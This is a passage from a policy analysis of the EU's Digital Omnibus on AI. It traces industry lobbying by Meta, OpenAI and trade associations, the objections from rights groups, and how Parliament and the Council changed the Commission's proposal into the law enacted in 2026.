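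Companies also lobbied some of these governments. Google sent the German government proposals on data protection in August, and the trade association Dot Europe wrote to the Danish government about using sensitive data for AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The governments' support was therefore not fully independent of the industry, although they had their own reasons to worry about a law they would have to enforce.

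The table orders the main demands on the AI Act roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Who | When the rules should apply | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Pause the whole Act until the EU reforms it | Remove the duties on general-purpose models; narrow the high-risk rules |
| 46 European executives | Two-year pause, including for general-purpose models | Further simplification |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Each high-risk requirement 12 months after its standard | End registration and separate rights assessments |
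| Hacktivate AI participants | Grace period until 2030 for smaller firms | Adopt international standards quickly |
| *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* | Labelling duties six months after the code is final | Raise the computing threshold; narrow the high-risk definition |
| Smyth, for Ireland | Enforcement dates linked to standards and guidance | Common definitions; less duplicate reporting |

OpenAI also sent the Commission its own response, which Blueprint 2.0 cites as a source of further recommendations. This report does not establish what the response asked for in detail. Those demands could matter a great deal, since a formal response is where a company would be most likely to ask for changes to particular articles.

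### The case against reopening the law

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than sixty groups, opposed any delay. EDRi (2025) argued that companies and authorities had been preparing for the AI Act for over a year, and that changing it would penalise those who had prepared early. Some member states had already passed laws to implement the Act. EDRi also warned that companies stop preparing when they think legislators may cut a rule, so even a proposal to simplify the law can create uncertainty.

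Industry also argued that the late standards created legal uncertainty. That is a reason to allow more time for the requirements that depend on the standards, but not to abolish the register, which companies can use without any standard.

EDRi also argued that the Commission should evaluate the law before rewriting it, since most of it did not yet apply. This is a good answer to Meta's claims about costs, but the benefits of the high-risk rules were just as untested, and companies would have to pay for compliance before anyone could measure the costs or the benefits.

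EDRi gave examples from policing to illustrate its concerns about fundamental rights. Hungary had permitted real-time facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. In Austria, a faulty facial recognition match had led to a person being wrongly imprisoned for two months in 2023. The Austrian case is more relevant to a delay, because the Act treats facial recognition on recorded images as high-risk. Real-time recognition by police falls mainly under the Act's bans, which had applied since February 2025, so the Hungarian case shows a failure of enforcement.

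Liberties warned that changes to the definition of high risk could let tools that rank or score people escape oversight, if the EU weakened the test of whether a system materially influences a decision. In CV screening, for example, a recruiter formally decides but may never look beyond the top ten names. Liberties also blamed industry for most of the delay to the standards. It cited research on how heavily companies influenced the standards process, but this doesn't prove that they slowed it down. The size of the committee and the novelty of the subject are also plausible explanations.

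WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, argued in its *Submission to Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that further delay would hold back a coordinated response to deceptive AI-generated content. It accepted that constructive criticism of a law is legitimate during its implementation, but wanted the EU to give supervisory authorities more resources rather than delay further.

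The critics also objected to the process. The Commission said in its call that it expected no negative effects on fundamental rights, before it had published a proposal. Pandit (2025), in *AIAL's Comments to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus*, also questioned removing red tape without assessing how this would affect rights. The consultation closed five weeks before the Commission published its proposal, which left little time to use the responses.

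### Pressure from Washington

The US government had been criticising EU rules since the start of Donald Trump's second term. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025, according to The Star. The same month, the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lobbied US senators to push back against laws such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes both episodes.

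American pressure to change the EU's platform and AI rules had increased by 29 October, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). But much of the US administration's anger was about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission included neither in its call for evidence. American pressure probably made the Commission more cautious about digital rules in general. It is harder to connect that pressure with a delay to the high-risk rules, because European manufacturers wanted a delay for their own reasons.

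### What the industry spent, and what OpenAI declared

The digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. They added up the budgets that companies and associations declare in the EU's Transparency Register. The total covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation*, 2025). Meta declared the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each.

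These numbers give a rough idea of the industry's resources. Companies report their own spending, and LobbyControl warns that the register contains inaccurate data, with some budgets probably too low and others implausibly high. The total also covers lobbying on every subject, including competition and online platforms, so it does not measure spending on the AI Act.

Attendance at the Commission's "reality checks", workshops on how rules work in practice, is better evidence of unequal access. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among 138 attendees at five workshops on the Omnibus. Companies know most about the costs of compliance, so inviting many of them is sensible, but hardly anyone was there to speak for rejected job applicants, who know things about CV screening that the toolmakers do not. DIGITALEUROPE and Allied for Startups are among the groups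 that have rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

OpenAI declared little spending on lobbying the German parliament and government. Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026) lists between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025, and the equivalent of a quarter of one full-time employee. These figures exclude lobbying in Brussels. OpenAI's listed aims were a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany and the creation of a German AI safety institute. It also listed its membership of Bitkom, the trade association that had asked for a 24-month pause. Companies often disagree with their trade associations, so membership does not prove that OpenAI wanted the pause.

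OpenAI wanted regulators to do more about competition. On 24 September 2025 it met the office of Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, and complained that it was difficult to compete with established companies. It raised concerns about Google, Microsoft and Apple, and urged officials to prevent large platforms from locking in their customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025).

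## The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law, and whose demands it met

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus as two proposals, one to amend the AI Act and the other to amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and several data and cybersecurity laws. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said that Europe "has not so far reaped the full benefits of the digital revolution" (quoted in Mondaq, *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*).

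### What the Commission proposed for the AI Act

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Under the proposal, once the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were ready, companies would have six months to comply for sensitive uses such as CV screening and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The final dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, in case that decision never came.

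Other parts of the proposal had little to do with late standards. The Commission wanted to:

- drop the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and ask governments to encourage training instead
- end registration for systems in sensitive areas whose makers had concluded that they were not high-risk
- let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to check AI systems for bias
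- give the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model
- extend some of the easier terms for small firms to slightly larger ones

Max Schrems of noyb, an Austrian privacy group, called the package "a gift to U.S. Big Tech". CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, welcomed it but wanted "bolder action", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. In the European Parliament, the centre-right EPP group welcomed the package, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left planned to reject it, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

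### What Parliament and the Council changed

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, set out their positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas traced where most of the changes came from.

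Both institutions rejected the conditional start and chose fixed dates, which gave companies certainty. The dates are the latest in the Commission's proposal, so companies also got the longest delay it allowed. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, can now plan around a known date. But if the standards are delayed by another year, it will face the same problem in late 2027 that it faced in 2025.

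Legislators also restored some of what the Commission wanted to remove. Parliament insisted on keeping companies' duty to train their staff, though in a weaker form. Companies must support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Legislators kept the registration requirement but deleted two items from the form. Companies may use sensitive data to look for bias only where this is "strictly necessary", while the Commission had proposed "necessary". A toolmaker could still meet the stricter test if it needs to know which applicants belong to a minority to tell whether its software marks them down.

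Parliament sometimes wanted looser rules than the Commission. It proposed moving all the product safety laws linked to the Act into a category where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The final law does this only for machinery, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing safety law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

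The largest addition was a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but the Council and Parliament each added a version in March, after "nudification" apps had spread.

### The law as enacted

The signed text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) delays the high-risk rules for sensitive uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

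The effect will last much longer for some systems, because the Act exempts those already on sale before a cut-off date, and that date has moved with the start date. If a company sells a CV-screening tool to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to others for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Software changes often, so many toolmakers will lose the exemption fairly soon, but the rule gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. The August 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems has not moved.

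Companies also got more time to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The Commission had proposed a grace period until February 2027 for systems on the market before August 2026. Parliament wanted November 2026, and the two sides settled on 2 December 2026.

The new bans began on the same day. They cover systems designed to make the prohibited images, as well as general systems that can readily produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies that offer general image generators, including OpenAI, therefore need to have working filters and respond to reported misuse. A user breaks the ban only by using such a system to make the prohibited images.

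The AI Office is now the sole supervisor under the Act of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also makes the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. National authorities remain responsible for other tools built on these models. For example, they would supervise a CV-screening tool that an independent firm built on an OpenAI model. If OpenAI sold a tool of its own, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model.

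A less noticed change tightened the rules by letting authorities fine model suppliers that fail in their duty to help the makers of high-risk systems comply.

The law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Legislators rewrote the parts of Article 113 that set dates for the bans and the high-risk rules, but kept the part that started the model duties on 2 August 2025. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the law as a broad pause. The law did weaken the staff training duty, which had applied since February 2025, so the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is wrong to claim that nothing already in force was rolled back.

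### The data protection proposal

The second proposal is not yet law, because the Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and to let companies train AI on such data on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Council of the EU announced its position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. That position would keep the current definition of personal data but make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb attacked it in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*. OpenAI may have more at stake here than in the high-risk delay, since its most specific complaint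 in the Blueprint was about data protection.

### Demands and outcomes

The table compares the main demands about the AI Act with the results. The OpenAI column covers the two editions of the Blueprint but not the company's separate response to the call for evidence.

| Issue | OpenAI | Meta, Google and trade associations | Commission proposal | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | No known request in 2025; supported easier deadlines in January 2026 | Meta: pause the whole Act. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE: wait until 12 months after standards or guidance | 6 or 12 months after a decision that standards are ready, with final dates | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
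| Duties on general-purpose models | No known request for relief | Meta: remove them. DIGITALEUROPE: exempt existing models from most of them | No postponement | No postponement |
| Registering systems judged not high-risk | None known | Dot Europe and DIGITALEUROPE: end it | End it | Keep it, with a shorter form |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | None known | Google: allow it for all systems and models | Allow it where necessary | Allow it where strictly necessary |
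| Supervision | Fewer regulators | European AI Forum: more consistent enforcement | AI Office supervises systems built on the same company's model | The same, extended to corporate groups |

Meta did not get its two largest demands, a pause of the whole Act and an end to the duties on models. The trade associations got more of what they asked for, especially on the delay.

Of OpenAI's complaints, the Omnibus most closely addresses the one about fragmented enforcement. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the company now deals mainly with one AI regulator instead of authorities in up to 27 countries. That is simpler for OpenAI, though the regulator is also better equipped to investigate it. Draghi and European start-up groups had made much the same complaint, so the change is weak evidence of who persuaded the Commission.

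### The January 2026 lobbying analysis

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made the most detailed case that industry had shaped the package. They went through the Commission's proposals article by article, compared each change with similar demands in lobbying papers, and concluded that the Commission appeared to be "bowing to this lobbying pressure".

The analysis found that three changes to the AI Act matched industry requests. Dot Europe and DIGITALEUROPE had asked for an end to registration. CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta had asked for a delay. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, had asked for wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias. This part of the analysis does not name OpenAI.

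The Commission also proposed to relax the GDPR's limits on decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, such as refusing a loan. The two groups judged that insurers' lobbying had probably been decisive here, although technology companies would benefit too. This makes their analysis more credible, because blaming the technology industry again would have suited their argument better.

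The Commission's proposals matched some company and industry requests much more closely than others. Dot Europe asked the Commission to stop requiring registration when a provider could justify its view that a system posed no significant risk, and the Commission proposed exactly that. The match was looser on people's right to see the data a company holds about them. Google had asked the German government to support an exception for requests that would take disproportionate effort. The Commission's proposed exception would also help companies refuse requests, but it applied to people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

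Matching lobbying papers to a proposal shows which requests succeeded, but not how many failed. Meta's request to remove the model duties failed, for example, as did DIGITALEUROPE's request to replace the fundamental rights assessment. Measuring influence would require counting the failures too, and comparing the industry's success rate with that of governments and rights groups.

Late standards explain the delay better than lobbying alone, because they account for which rules the Commission proposed to postpone. Those were the high-risk rules, which depended on unfinished standards. The Commission left the dates alone for the duties on general-purpose models, which did not depend on those standards and whose Code of Practice was ready. If pressure from the largest American developers had been the main cause, the Commission would more likely have eased the general-purpose model duties, which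 fall on those developers directly.

Pressure from governments is the other main rival explanation. Ireland asked for enforcement to be linked to standards and guidance, which is close to what the Commission proposed. Companies had lobbied some governments, but many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act, so they had their own reason to want a delay.

The Commission reportedly rejected a pause in September 2025, but it proposed a delay in November. In between, the standards bodies announced emergency measures and companies responded to the consultation. Either could have changed officials' minds, so the timing does not show what led to the proposal.

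The case that lobbying influenced the Commission is strongest on registration. Late standards gave no reason to abolish it, and the Commission's proposal closely followed what the associations wanted. However, the Commission also had a general target of cutting paperwork by 25%, which could have led it to the same idea. The legislature did not adopt the change.

The two groups overstated what the proposal would have done. They wrote that ending registration would remove any public oversight of a company's decision that its system was not high-risk, but authorities could still have asked to see the company's reasoning. They also wrote that the delay would let companies sell risky systems "without any safeguards". But the GDPR and discrimination law apply to a CV-screening tool even during the delay, although a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove discrimination if nobody has had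 to test or document the tool.

### The replies and the missing impact assessment

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five trade associations to respond to the January analysis. The three companies did not reply. The Centre reports the rejections from DIGITALEUROPE and other associations as responses to a second publication, from February, about lobbying against the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. Some of the replies may address both publications. The Centre did not ask OpenAI to respond.

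The Commission argued that Europe could have lighter rules without losing protection. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, which summarises the data proposal, the Commission wanted to "radically lighten the regulatory load" while keeping the highest standards. Legislators likewise wrote in the AI law's recitals that the changes would not reduce the protection the Act seeks to achieve. This is plausible for the shorter registration form but harder to accept for the delay, at least as it affects people who apply for jobs before December 2027.

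Critics also complained that the Commission had not done a full impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It published a staff working document instead, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists among its references. The €5 billion estimate covers savings from lighter rules, but not what people would lose if a safeguard were delayed or removed.

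The Commission had a reasonable excuse for not fully assessing the delay, because a full assessment might have taken until after the rules were due to start. But it put permanent changes in the same urgent proposal, although nothing required it to decide on registration or staff training by August 2026. Meta's objection to adding duties without assessing their cost applies equally to removing duties without assessing their benefits.

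### The position in December 2026

The Commission is still working on the Digital Fitness Check, which OpenAI wanted to use to align definitions and thresholds. It opened the consultation the day it proposed the Omnibus and closed it on 11 March 2026. It planned to adopt the results in the first quarter of 2027, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The broad evaluation will therefore come after the first round of amendments.

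OpenAI still presents itself as willing to follow the existing rules. At the end of July, it explained how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code of Practice (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires model providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Euractiv noted that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be, so the missing report does not prove a breach.

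Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The high-risk rules are still a year away, so if the Fitness Check leads to another proposal in 2027, legislators could amend them again before any company has had to follow them.
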